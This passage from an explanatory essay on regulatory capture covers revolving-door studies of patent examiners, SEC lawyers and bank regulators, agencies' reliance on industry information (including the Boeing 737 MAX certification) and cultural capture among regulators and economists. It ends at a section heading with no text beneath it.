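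Firms might simply have hired examiners who happened to be generous to them, so Tabakovic and Wollmann also looked at firms that never hired the examiner but had offices in the same postal district as the one that did. Examiners were more generous to those firms too, by about 5 percentage points, compared with 8.5 for the future employer. These examiners also favoured firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to look for work, but examiners who stayed in government did not. Leniency toward future employers averaged 16 percentage points in years of strong job growth and 7.4 in weak ones. These patterns are hard to explain unless examiners were thinking about jobs.

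Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21 to 27 per cent fewer citations from later patents, which suggests that they were worse. Leniency may not explain the whole difference. In the example above, the extra patents make up about 14 per cent of the 79, so average citations would fall by only 14 per cent even if nobody cited the extra ones. The rest could be chance, since the estimates are imprecise, or the applications may have been weaker to begin with.

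None of this required a deal. Tabakovic and Wollmann think an examiner may avoid annoying a firm that might soon offer them a job. They call the result regulatory capture, but it would meet Carpenter and Moss's definition only if the law firms had deliberately encouraged it. Explicit bargains also occur. Darleen Druyun, a senior US Air Force official, received a nine-month jail sentence for inflating the price of a Boeing aircraft lease before she went to work for the company.

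### Officials who gained from being strict

At the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, lawyers who left for private practice seem to have been tougher than their colleagues. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) studied 336 SEC lawyers and the 284 civil cases they brought over false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31 per cent of the lawyers left to join private law firms.

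The difference was clearest among lawyers who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC. Joining a firm in the top quarter for such work, rather than one with a typical amount, was associated with 28 per cent higher damages in the cases the lawyer had brought. Criminal proceedings were also 6.8 per cent more likely, and charges against the chief executive 7.4 per cent more likely. Talent alone doesn't easily explain this, since lawyers who left for other kinds of law firm were no tougher than those who stayed.

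A more serious problem is that the data begin only once the SEC has filed charges. A lawyer who wanted to help a future client could have dropped the case earlier. Dropping weaker cases as favours would even make lawyers look strict, because the remaining cases would be stronger. deHaan and colleagues checked cases that had attracted heavy press coverage, which are harder to drop, and found no difference, but this is only an indirect test. They also found some signs of leniency among lawyers who worked in Washington or joined firms with many former SEC staff, whose contacts one would expect to be the most valuable.

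Bank regulators also seem to leave for the private sector more often when enforcement is intense. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) found this pattern in about 34,000 careers collected from a professional networking website. If banks rewarded leniency, regulators should have left most often when enforcement was light. Lucca and colleagues suggest that regulators learn the rules in government and then sell what they have learned. But banks in trouble with regulators may also need more help from people with contacts, and data on job moves can't show how any one regulator treated any one bank.

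The heads of agencies show a similar pattern. *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway* (Duchin and Wang, 2024) studied people who ran 50 federal agencies between 2000 and 2022. About 69 per cent had worked in the private sector before their appointment, and 64 per cent went there afterwards. Agencies run by people with private-sector experience brought 53 per cent more enforcement actions a year and imposed nearly six times as much in penalties. A later version of the study, *Navigating the Revolving Door* (Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang, 2025), also found stricter enforcement. These comparisons are based on past jobs, so they are a poor test of whether the hope of a future job makes officials strict. A president who wants an active agency may also look for somebody from business to run it, so private-sector experience may not be what causes the stricter enforcement.

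Strictness of this kind isn't always good for the public. Agency heads with private-sector experience were also 45 to 60 per cent more likely to issue unusually complex rules. Duchin and Wang think these officials may be building "bureaucratic capital", meaning knowledge and connections that firms need because the rules are complex.

### Selling contacts after leaving

US law bars senior federal staff from contacting their former agency on anyone's behalf for a year after they leave. They can still work for a company the agency regulates and advise colleagues behind the scenes. The ban applies only to people whose base salary reaches a threshold, which was $172,400 in 2021. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) points out that this gave anyone who hoped to sell their contacts a reason to keep their salary just below the threshold.

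The study used nearly 22 million payroll records for federal civilian staff from 2004 to 2021, with one record per employee per year. In 33 of the 166 agencies analysed, too many people earned slightly less than the threshold for chance to be a likely explanation. A repeat of the test with a false threshold $20,000 lower found the pattern in only two agencies. The SEC was exempt from the ban until 2014, and its staff's salaries began to cluster below the threshold only after the exemption ended.

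Kalmenovitz and colleagues report that 49 per cent of staff in the 33 agencies responded to the ban, and that they were willing to give up about $6,400 a year. The 49 per cent refers only to people who would otherwise have earned just above the salary threshold, because it is based on the number of people missing from a narrow range of salaries there. Among employees of these agencies whose careers the researchers could follow, only 4.3 per cent were ever within $5,000 below the threshold. Employees who had been in that range were more likely to leave government, and those who left were more than twice as likely as others to become lobbyists, although very few did.

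This is strong evidence that some officials expect to make money from their contacts, but it doesn't show that they do their jobs differently. Kalmenovitz and colleagues tested that by studying what happened when the ban reached the SEC. Lawyers paid above the threshold, who now had worse prospects outside government, brought more enforcement actions. The researchers also found that the 33 agencies issued fewer rules than the others and demanded 2.1 million fewer hours of paperwork, measured monthly. This comparison is weaker evidence because it compares financial regulators with bodies as different as the Social Security Administration.

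Companies that hire former officials seem to win more government business. Emery and Faccio looked at officials who joined a company within two years of leaving an agency. In a given year after such a hire, the company's chance of winning a contract from that agency was 74 to 87 per cent higher than it had been three or more years before the hire. They found no increase when the official had been out of government for longer, as one would expect if contacts and inside knowledge lose value over time.

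The timing isn't as clear as that suggests, because the chance of a contract was already 75 per cent higher in the year before the official arrived. Companies may have hired some officials to reward past favours, or to help carry out contracts they had already won. After hiring a former official, companies were more than twice as likely to renegotiate a contract, and the price increases they obtained from the government were 24 per cent larger. This happened mainly with simple contracts, so unusually difficult work probably wasn't the reason.

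Contacts seem to matter less when an agency writes rules. Dwidar and Thomas's *The Limits of the Revolving Door* examined about 2,000 public comments that interest groups sent to agencies between 2000 and 2016. It used plagiarism-detection software to measure how much of each comment's wording appeared in the final rule. Groups that employed former agency officials as lobbyists did no better than others. This method can't detect when a lobbyist gets a requirement deleted. Like other studies of comments, the paper also misses lobbying before a rule is proposed, when private contacts would probably be most useful.

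### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement disappears once officials' strictness in general is separated from their strictness toward possible employers. Emery and Faccio describe research by Elisabeth Kempf on 245 analysts at the credit rating agency Moody's. Investment banks tended to hire the more accurate analysts, but an analyst who had been lenient toward a particular bank was more likely to get a job there. Patent examiners who later left for law firms were also lenient toward future and prospective employers. Apart from that leniency, they granted patents that attracted 6 to 9 per cent more citations than their colleagues' patents did. The SEC lawyers and bank regulators may likewise have been strict in general and lenient toward a few firms, which studies of average strictness would miss.

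What impresses a future employer also depends on the regulator's job. A patent examiner deals directly with the law firm that may later offer work, and a rejection makes more work for that firm. An SEC lawyer usually prosecutes one company and then goes to work for a law firm that defends others, and that firm may be glad to hire someone who was hard to beat.

Officials also differ in how much they can decide alone, and a favour is easier to give and harder for others to see when one person decides. A supervisor has to approve a junior patent examiner's decisions, but Tabakovic and Wollmann describe this approval as mostly a "rubber stamp". By contrast, an SEC lawyer argues in court against opponents who will notice mistakes, and many people work on a new rule, which also goes through a public comment period.

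The two SEC studies are harder to reconcile. deHaan and colleagues found that lawyers who left had been tougher, while Kalmenovitz and colleagues found that lawyers brought more cases when the law made leaving less attractive. Both findings could be right if lawyers who want to leave bring fewer cases but fight them harder. The second study is better evidence on whether the prospect of outside jobs causes leniency, because it examines a change in the law instead of comparing people who chose different careers. But it covers only highly paid lawyers and one kind of restriction.

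How the new employer pays may matter too. Charles-Cadogan (2026), in *A Regulator's Career Option*, models a future job at a regulated firm as an option to exchange a government salary for a share of the firm's value. Suppose an official earning $200,000 could get a job worth 0.1 per cent of a bank. If the bank is worth $300 million, the official would gain $100,000 by moving. Now suppose that lax supervision makes the bank equally likely to be worth $100 million or $500 million. Its average value is still $300 million, but the official's average gain rises to $150,000, because they would stay in government in the bad case and gain $300,000 by moving in the good one. An official could therefore profit from letting a bank take risks even if those risks didn't raise its average value. Charles-Cadogan uses the failures of Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank as illustrations, but doesn't claim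 that the model explains what their supervisors did.

### What bans and cooling-off periods cost

A rule that bars former officials from industry, or makes them wait before joining it, reduces the reward for leniency. It also reduces the reward for skill and makes government a less attractive place to work. Agencies already struggle to keep people. Lucca and colleagues found that 88 per cent of those who entered bank regulation in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with 64 per cent of those who entered two decades later, and that the best-educated left soonest. A patent examiner with two years' experience earns about $75,000 to $104,000, while a patent attorney can start on $160,000.

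Restrictions may also change who applies. Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues (2025), in *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection*, studied US states that restricted what legislators could do after leaving office. Fewer new candidates ran, with the biggest drops among moderates and independents, and sitting legislators were less likely to leave. Agency staff may respond differently because they don't have to win elections. The researchers didn't measure capture, but they write in a Cato Institute brief that such laws may reduce it.

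Kalmenovitz and colleagues used their payroll results to build a model of how other policies might work.

| Change in policy | Effect on leniency | Effect on the supply of people to government |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the one-year ban to two years | −0.5% | −0.13% |
| Abolish the ban | +1.7% | +0.2% |
| Double the chance of catching lenient officials | −50% | −4.1% |

For every 1 per cent of staff that the government loses, the longer ban reduces leniency by about 4 per cent and better detection by about 12 per cent. The ban does little in the model partly because officials can avoid it by keeping their salaries below the threshold, and a longer ban gives them more reason to do so. Better detection would require somebody to recognise leniency when it happened, which is hard. Tabakovic and Wollmann needed a million applications to find it among patent examiners, and even then could not have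 said which patents were favours.

A ban that is harder to avoid may work better. Emery and Faccio cite Tenekedjieva's 2020 study of state insurance commissioners, 38 per cent of whom moved to the insurance industry when their terms ended. Those who moved had been more lenient in office, and laws that restricted such moves led to stricter supervision.

Officials may bring loyalties from earlier jobs, which rules about future jobs don't address. An article from the McCombs School of Business, *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?*, describes Kubic, Silva and Toynbee's 2026 study of SEC staff who review company filings. Reviewers from industry showed a bias that faded over several years at the agency. Cooling-off rules typically apply for only one or two years and mostly cover direct ties to a former employer.

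The need for restrictions also varies between agencies. Eckstein, Granov and Shillo reported on the CLS Blue Sky Blog in 2025 that 495 of the 6,430 directors and executives at the largest American companies had come from government. Many of the 495 had worked for the armed forces or the Federal Reserve, but few or none for the Environmental Protection Agency or the Federal Aviation Administration. The researchers argue for rules that depend on the agency and on the official's new job.

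At the patent office, De Chiara and Schwarz's conditional ban might make an examiner who had granted a law firm's applications wait before joining that firm. But examiners who wanted to work there would then have a reason to reject the firm's good applications. Tabakovic and Wollmann also warn that restrictions could drive away the people who seem to make better decisions on most applications.

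## Relying on the regulated party for information

Limits on future jobs do not solve the problem of information dependence, in which an overseer who wants no favours still has to ask the regulated party for the facts. A health inspector needs the cook to say how long the chicken sat out on Tuesday. If the restaurant buys a new kind of low-temperature cooker, the inspector may be able to read every temperature it records and still need the manufacturer's engineers to say whether the food is safe. A large restaurant chain might answer a simple question with 10,000 pages of temperature logs, which the inspector could understand but would not have time to read.

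Each problem needs a different remedy. An unannounced visit may uncover a hidden fact, but it won't help an inspector who can't interpret what they see. A food scientist on the inspector's staff would help with that. Demanding more records makes the last problem worse.

### When only the industry understands the problem

*The Regulation and Self-Regulation of a Complex Industry* (McCarty, 2017) models an agency that finds it very hard to develop its own expertise. The regulated firm holds most of the knowledge about what each policy would do, and the agency can learn only by monitoring how the firm regulates itself.

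In a simplified example, a regulator must decide how much capital, meaning money that can absorb losses, a bank should hold for every $100 it lends. The bank knows what amount would be best for the public but wants to hold $3 less. The regulator knows only that the best amount lies within a range r dollars wide, with every value equally likely. The harm from a wrong requirement is the square of the error. If the regulator accepts the bank's figure, the requirement is $3 too low and the harm is always 9. If it ignores the bank and picks the middle of the range, the average harm is r²/12.

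| Where the regulator knows the best amount lies | Average harm from ignoring the bank | Harm from accepting the bank's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Between $10 and $14 | 1.3 | 9 |
| Between $9 and $15 | 3 | 9 |
| Between $6 and $18 | 12 | 9 |

The regulator can't fix this by adding $3 to the bank's proposal, because a bank that expected this would propose $6 too little. In the last row, an honest regulator therefore does better by deferring to the bank than by regulating blindly. Expert staff who could narrow that range to between $9 and $15 would reduce the harm to 3, which is less than under either of those approaches.

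Similarly, McCarty's main result is that outcomes lean further towards what the firm wants as policy becomes more complex. This happens in the model even if nobody offers the agency a bribe or a job. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, this deference would be capture only if the firm had worked to bring it about, for example by making its business harder to understand.

Making the agency stricter may not help. In McCarty's model, a firm whose aims differ from the agency's invests less in regulating itself, because it fears that the agency will use the results against it, and this leaves the agency with less to learn from. For example, a bank that found a cheap way to measure its risks might show the regulator that a tougher rule was practical, so the bank has a reason not to look for such a method.

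*Complexity, Capacity, and Capture*, McCarty's chapter in Carpenter and Moss's collection, describes the choice American reformers faced after the 2007 financial crisis. Some wanted to break up large banks or restrict what they could sell, and others wanted the government to stay out. The Dodd-Frank reforms left the industry's basic structure alone but gave agencies more capacity to monitor it. This approach depends on agencies building the expertise that McCarty's later model assumes they struggle to get. Making banks simpler would be another way to narrow the range in the table.

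### When the agency has to consider everything

Even an agency with capable staff can receive more information than it can read. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) used the term "information capture" for control over rulemaking that a party gains through excessive information and the burden of processing it. American law requires an agency to consider every comment it receives on a proposed rule. Comments can be any length, and the people who send them do none of the agency's work of reading them. Appeal courts limit the pages, margins and even the font size of lawyers' briefs. Wagner called the lack of similar limits in rulemaking "filter failure".

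Suppose an industry sends an agency 50 technical objections, and answering each one properly costs $10,000. A public-interest group with $100,000 can answer ten of them. The agency has to deal with the other 40 alone. The industry may sue over any objection the agency handles badly, but nobody is likely to sue the agency for conceding too easily. The agency therefore has a reason to concede some points even if its staff believe in strict rules.

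Wagner argued that this can happen even when officials are determined to resist, or when the industry isn't trying to manipulate them. Companies send too much information partly because court rulings reward them for putting every possible objection on record. A poorly funded group can also use information in this way if it knows the subject well or cares enough about it. Wagner's concept is therefore broader than Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, which requires intent.

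The legal scholar Steven Croley found little or no support for the idea, and argued that a group's opponents will correct incomplete or biased information. They can do so only if they take part. In *Rulemaking in the Shade*, Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011) examined participation in 90 US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules on toxic air pollution. They chose the EPA partly because it is generally considered resistant to bribes, gifts and the revolving door.

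Before the EPA published a proposed rule, it recorded an average of 84 informal contacts with industry, nine with state regulators and 0.7 with public-interest groups. Once the public could comment, industry sent about 81 per cent of the comments. Public-interest groups sent about 4 per cent and commented on fewer than half of the rules. Major newspapers covered only 12 of the 90 rules, so there was little public attention to make up for the groups' absence.

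These figures show that the opponents Croley describes were often missing, but they are weaker evidence that industry overwhelmed the agency. Companies had another 86 contacts per rule because the EPA formally asked them for information, and the EPA also began more than a third of the informal correspondence. Much of the contact happened because the EPA needed facts that only the companies had. Each rule also drew only about 40 comments, though a few long comments can take more work than hundreds of short ones.

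The EPA made an average of 13 changes to each proposal after reading the comments, and 83 per cent of them weakened the rule. Rules that attracted more comments from industry also had more weakening changes, with a correlation of 0.56. But weakening changes were also more common where public-interest groups had commented more, even though those groups would not have asked for weaker rules. Wagner and colleagues think this is because comments from the two sides rise together. Another possibility is that badly drafted or costly proposals attract more comments from everyone and need more changes.

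Wagner and colleagues could not tell large changes from small ones, and their coders often disagreed about how to classify the changes. The EPA may also have made its first proposals stricter than it wanted, expecting to weaken them later. The study is good evidence that most of the communication came from one side, but only suggestive evidence about how much this weakened the rules.

Environmental groups may have accidentally made the EPA more dependent on companies for information. Congress told the agency to write more than a hundred of these rules within a decade, and environmentalists went to court to enforce the deadlines. An agency with less time to gather facts itself relies more on the companies that already have them.

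### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relies on manufacturers for judgement as well as facts. It must certify the design of a new airliner before the aircraft can carry passengers, and it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do part of the checking on its behalf. On the 737 MAX, Boeing's engineers designed the systems and assessed their safety, and other Boeing employees, authorised by the FAA, checked much of this work against FAA rules. An FAA office supervised Boeing's certification unit, and the FAA made some decisions itself, including how much training pilots would need. It approved the aircraft in March 2017.

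The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and these could push its nose up too far in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose back down. MCAS could act on a reading from a single sensor, so one faulty sensor could make it push the nose down repeatedly. This happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

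Boeing had a strong financial reason to play down MCAS. It wanted regulators to let pilots who already flew the 737 switch to the MAX without simulator training, and it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed that training. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the tail much further. In 2021 the company admitted that two of its pilots had deceived FAA officials about this change. Those officials, who decided what training pilots would need, removed MCAS from their training report, and airlines' manuals left it out. Other FAA officials did know about the change, so the agency also failed to share information internally.

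The FAA also did not learn of a simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, a result the pilot considered catastrophic. The safety assessment assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds.

In *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed both Boeing and the FAA. They attributed the FAA's "grossly insufficient oversight" to regulatory capture. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists among the main causes a culture of concealment at Boeing and "conflicted" representation, in which Boeing employees who were supposed to act for the FAA failed to pass on important information. Republicans on the committee called the report "partisan", according to Airline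 Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

The Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General (2021) put more emphasis on the certification process. *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established procedure, but that the FAA's guidance did not deal adequately with new technology in an old design. The MAX was the twelfth variation on an aircraft from 1967. The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and the agency was still short of engineering resources in 2021, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021).

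### Was the FAA captured or short of resources?

Boeing's deception fits the under-resourcing explanation. A company doesn't need to deceive an agency that will approve whatever it wants. The two pilots apparently expected the training officials to ask for more training if they knew about the change to MCAS, so at least those officials were not under Boeing's control. The FAA might have discovered the change itself if it had had more engineers and better communication between its offices.

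A shortage of engineers can't explain why FAA managers sometimes overruled agency specialists who had found a problem. Some specialists wanted Boeing to protect the MAX's rudder cable from debris in case an engine broke apart, but FAA managers accepted Boeing's argument that this wasn't necessary. The agency had already done the technical work, so more specialists would have made little difference unless managers listened to them.

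The FAA's response to the first crash is also hard to blame on missing information. In December 2018, an FAA analysis estimated that the MAX might have around 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed MCAS. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. Officials believed that a warning to pilots would be enough in the meantime. That may have been an honest mistake, but they knew about the danger when they made it.

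Ignorance explains much of the original approval of MCAS, while the treatment of the FAA's specialists is better evidence of capture. But that evidence does not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard, because managers may have found Boeing's technical arguments convincing. The House committee reasoned that the regulatory system must be broken because an aircraft that met the rules had crashed twice. That is good evidence that the rules were bad, but they could have been bad for reasons other than capture.

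The two explanations are also connected. Manufacturers had lobbied for more delegation, and when an agency delegates technical work, its own engineers get less practice at judging it. A government that delegates more because it is short of engineers can therefore make the shortage worse.

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including software that can move an aircraft's controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, and it must check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates decisions on a critical new feature. The Act lets the FAA punish managers who interfere with its representatives. The FAA also accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations.

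In February 2024, an expert panel created by the Act reported that Boeing had reorganised its certification unit and made retaliation against the FAA's representatives harder, though still possible. The FAA renewed Boeing's delegated certification authority for three years from June 2025. In September 2025, it began to return some of the final checks on individual aircraft that it had taken away from Boeing after the crashes. Boeing and the FAA now carry out these checks in alternate weeks.

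### Why agencies ask industry for help

It would be expensive for the FAA to certify aircraft without delegating work to manufacturers. In March 2019 the agency's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators that it would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year to do all the work it delegated. He was defending his agency's methods, so the estimate may be high. But flying also became much safer over two decades in which the FAA delegated work, and one disastrous certification doesn't show that the agency would have done better on the others by itself.

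Regulators may also need companies' information to write a strict rule. Congress told the EPA to base its limits for existing factories on what the cleanest 12 per cent in each industry had achieved. The EPA couldn't calculate these limits without knowing what factories emitted and what equipment they used. One EPA official said the alternative was to write ridiculous rules from textbooks "because we don't fully understand what the hell we are regulating". Some of the changes that weakened the air pollution rules may have removed expensive requirements that would have cleaned very little air.

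The Regulatory Review's *Enlightened Regulatory Capture* goes further and suggests that legislatures can deliberately use private expertise to advance public goals. The numbers in the banking example support this kind of reliance when a regulator has no other information. But regulators often have other sources. The EPA commissioned more than 20 contractor studies for an average rule, and some states gave it the permits they had already issued to factories. With such sources, an agency can use what companies tell it and also check it.

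### Testing, penalties and a seat for the public

Independent tests give an agency facts without relying on the company. They work only if the company can't influence them, and a tester whom the company chooses and pays may be reluctant to find fault. A company may influence even the agency's own tests. Before the MAX returned to service, the FAA used a simulator to measure how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. The staff of the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the tests. A whistleblower had told them that Boeing officials reminded the pilots beforehand which switch to use. European regulators did their own review and test flights, and persuaded Boeing to develop an additional check on the sensors.

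Penalties for withholding information are meant to make companies volunteer what tests might miss. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA. Only $243.6 million was a fine, and most of the rest was compensation for airlines. If a company could gain $100 million by hiding a fact, a fine of that size would deter it only if it thought its chance of being caught was at least 41 per cent. Prosecutors also have trouble holding individuals responsible. A jury acquitted one of the two Boeing pilots in the case in 2022, and the government never charged the other.

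The crashes cost Boeing around $20 billion, far more than the fine, yet the risk of such a loss had not made the company disclose everything. Its employees may not have expected a crash. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the MAX's chief project engineer approved MCAS without fully understanding it. Penalties can only make people reveal dangers they know about. Penalties may also encourage companies to send an agency everything they have, which creates the problem that Wagner described.

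Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, argue that to regulate AI through disclosure, an agency needs enough expertise to identify the information that matters and to verify it. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, prefers general laws against fraud and harm to specialised technology rules. Courts could then decide cases on evidence that both sides had tested. That would reduce agencies' dependence on industry, but courts usually act after somebody has been hurt.

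Wagner proposes making companies filter the information they send to agencies. Courts could also defer less to an agency when only one side took part in writing a rule, and officials could write early drafts without pressure from companies or the threat of lawsuits. Agencies might now use AI systems to summarise submissions, although they would then depend on those systems to identify what matters.

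In *Tripartism*, an article first published in 1991, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued that inspectors and firms cooperate best when they deal with each other repeatedly and inspectors have discretion, but that the same conditions make capture and corruption easier. Rotating inspectors or limiting their discretion makes capture harder but also damages cooperation. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed keeping the close relationship and giving a public-interest group the same information as the regulator, a seat in negotiations and the same right to take a firm to court.

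Under this arrangement, a mine owner who persuaded an inspector to ignore a danger would also have to persuade the miners' union, which would have seen the same evidence. The group could still become too friendly with the firm, or pursue its own interests at the public's expense, so Ayres and Braithwaite wanted other groups to be able to compete for its place. They also argued that some forms of capture are desirable, since a regulator and a firm that trust each other may find a solution better for both and for the public. The article *Self-Interest and Responsive Regulation* objects that they underestimated the many subtle ways interest groups exert influence.

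Public-interest groups already had the right to comment on the air pollution rules, but they did not comment on more than half of them. A seat in negotiations would take even more time and technical knowledge than a written comment, so a group would probably need money for its own experts to make use of it.

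## Cultural capture: when regulators come to think like the industry

Officials who rely on companies for information spend much of their working lives with the companies' staff, and they may gradually come to see problems as the industry does. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, called this cultural capture. He wanted to explain, without assuming that officials were corrupt, why American agencies gave banks so much of what they asked for in the two decades before the 2007–2009 financial crisis.

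One of his examples is a 1992 lawsuit in which Barbara Smiley, a California resident, sued Citibank for charging credit card late fees that she said broke Californian law. During the case, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, proposed a regulation that classed late fees as interest. Under federal law, Citibank then had to follow only the rules of South Dakota, where it had put its credit card business. Twenty-five states supported Smiley, while fifteen states, the bankers' association and the OCC supported Citibank. The Supreme Court deferred to the OCC, and the bank won.

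The OCC's position was reasonable enough, because a bank that can ignore fifty different sets of fee rules has lower costs and may lend more cheaply. But officials heard plausible arguments on both sides and still agreed with the banks so often. Kwak's explanation is that people judge an argument partly by who is making it.

### Identity, status and relationships

People tend to trust members of their own group, even when they were assigned to it at random. Kwak cites an experiment in which trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own randomly assigned platoon more than members of other platoons. A bank regulator may similarly see bankers as colleagues and consumer advocates as outsiders. Before 2010, no federal agency's main job was to protect bank customers, so people rarely became bank regulators for that purpose. That year, staff from the new Consumer Financial Protection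 Bureau visited a large financial institution. When an executive mistook an official from the institution's usual regulator for one of the visitors, the official replied, "No, I'm one of you."

How regulators see their own job also affects which arguments appeal to them. In the Smiley case, the argument about cheaper credit would have appealed more to an official who wanted to keep markets efficient than to one who wanted to protect ordinary people from big companies. Identity can work against an industry too, since people who join the Environmental Protection Agency probably already care about the environment. Officials may also identify with a group wider than the industry. *The Culture of Central Banking* describes central bankers, regulators, market insiders and their academic supporters as one community, and quotes somebody who felt more comfortable with foreign central bankers than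 with ordinary Japanese people.

Kwak's second channel of cultural capture is status. In one experiment, researchers called some participants "stars", supposedly for doing well in a quiz but in effect at random. Other players then offered the stars more money in a bargaining game. Before the financial crisis, bankers had wealth and glamour, and at one point financial firms hired 40 per cent of the Princeton students who went straight into work after graduating.

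Kwak thinks prestige matters most when officials can't judge an argument for themselves. For example, banks wanted to use their own statistical models to work out how much capital they needed. The old rules treated every mortgage as half as risky as every commercial loan. Famous economists supported the theory behind the new models, although nobody had tested it in practice. An official who couldn't follow the mathematics had to choose between a rule everyone knew was crude and one that impressive people recommended.

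The third channel is relationships, because people care what their regular contacts think of them. Kwak cites a study in which supermarket cashiers' speed depended on how productive the colleagues behind them were, but only if they often worked the same shifts. A regulator who will see the same bank lawyer next month also has a reason to avoid unpleasantness. In early 2011 the chair of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, said the agency had held 475 meetings in five months, probably more than 90 per cent of them with large institutions or corporations.

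A narrow circle of contacts also limits what officials hear. In *Preventing Economists' Capture*, Zingales (2014) repeats a Treasury official's story that during the financial crisis, every caller from Manhattan's area code advised buying the banks' toxic assets.

The experiments are good evidence that people behave this way in games and supermarkets, but none involved regulators making policy. Several of Kwak's examples also date from after the crisis. They make it plausible that identity, status and relationships helped the banks before 2007, but they don't show that any particular decision would have been different without these influences.

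### Economists who depend on the industries they study

Kwak suggests that agencies could use outside academics to check their reasoning. Zingales, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, warns that economists face much the same pressures as regulators. Many of them need data that only companies have. After one of his younger colleagues wrote a favourable paper about payday loans, a payday lender offered her a field study. The lender had no say over her conclusions, but it had to approve the study, and an embarrassing result would have put further work with the company in doubt.

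Companies can influence research in this way even if every economist is honest. If lenders share data only with economists who already think well of payday loans, the studies that use those data will tend to be favourable. ProMarket describes a similar case in ride-hailing. Neither Uber nor Lyft shared its data with the economist Barrios and his co-authors, who were investigating whether ride-hailing had increased fatal accidents. Uber shared data with two other academics, who wrote a paper with its current and former employees. The *Journal of Political Economy*, whose editors included Uber's former chief economist, accepted the paper.

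Economists' careers are another source of pressure. Companies can offer them board seats and consulting work, and defendants in large lawsuits usually spend more on expert witnesses than plaintiffs do. Journals add to the pressure because economists can submit a paper to only one at a time, and each may ask for several rounds of revision. An editor who leans towards business can therefore strongly influence a young economist who needs to publish before a tenure decision.

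Zingales tested for bias using the 150 papers on executive pay most downloaded from a research website before 2008. He judged from the abstracts that 15 per cent of the papers defended current levels of pay or called them too low, while 21 per cent called them too high. The leading economics journals were significantly more likely to publish papers in the first group and less likely to publish those in the second. Papers that defended pay levels also received more citations than others with the same number of downloads.

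This evidence is only suggestive. The comparison of views on pay levels depends on about 50 papers, which Zingales classified himself. Journalists and campaigners who never write academic papers may download critical papers, which would make those papers' citations look low relative to their downloads. He also found no significant bias in finance journals, where one might expect the industry's influence to be strongest. He attributes this to those journals' faster decisions, which give editors less power.

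Zingales also looked at a regular survey of leading economists. Those who had served on a corporate board were four times as likely as the others to disagree that the typical chief executive is overpaid. They were no more confident in their answers, as they might have been if they understood pay better. Companies may also choose directors who already sympathise with them. Zingales replies that this would still give economists a reason to favour business, as it would for regulators. That is a fair point about career incentives, but it doesn't show that serving on a board changes economists' views.

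### Persuasion, ideology or capture

Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, writes that cultural capture is hard to tell apart from "plain old ideology". From Ronald Reagan onwards, presidents who favoured deregulation appointed officials who had wanted looser rules for banks long before they came to Washington. Conservative think tanks and much of academic finance supported the same policy. Kwak accepts this and claims only that cultural capture probably contributed to deregulation. Because people have always favoured their friends, he also has to explain why deregulation happened when it did. He suggests that social influence became stronger as finance grew more complicated, lobbying increased and bankers' pay rose further above officials' salaries.

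Researchers could try to separate these influences by comparing regulators with similar people who had little contact with banks. Suppose that support for looser rules rose from 40 to 60 per cent among economists who never dealt with banks, and from 40 to 70 per cent among bank regulators. A general change of opinion could then explain 20 points of the regulators' 30-point rise. Contact with banks might explain the other 10, but so might presidents' choice of appointees. The general change could also involve capture, but only if firms had worked to produce it.

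Researchers could also check whose judgement turns out better. Suppose examiners who are new to their banks rate 100 banks as sound, and six later get into trouble. If examiners with years at their banks are lenient because they know more, fewer than six in every 100 banks they rate as sound should get into trouble. If they are lenient because they have grown sympathetic, more than six should. The test needs many banks, because a sensible decision can still end badly. Kwak makes this point about the crisis, although he doubts that it was simply bad luck.

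In 2005 the economist Raghuram Rajan told the Federal Reserve's main policy conference that financial liberalisation was making the world's financial system less stable. A Fed governor and a former Treasury secretary criticised him strongly, and the Fed did not change its policy. Officials may have dismissed Rajan because he challenged a view their circle admired, or they may have considered his argument carefully and got it wrong.

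### Examiners inside banks and inspectors who rotate

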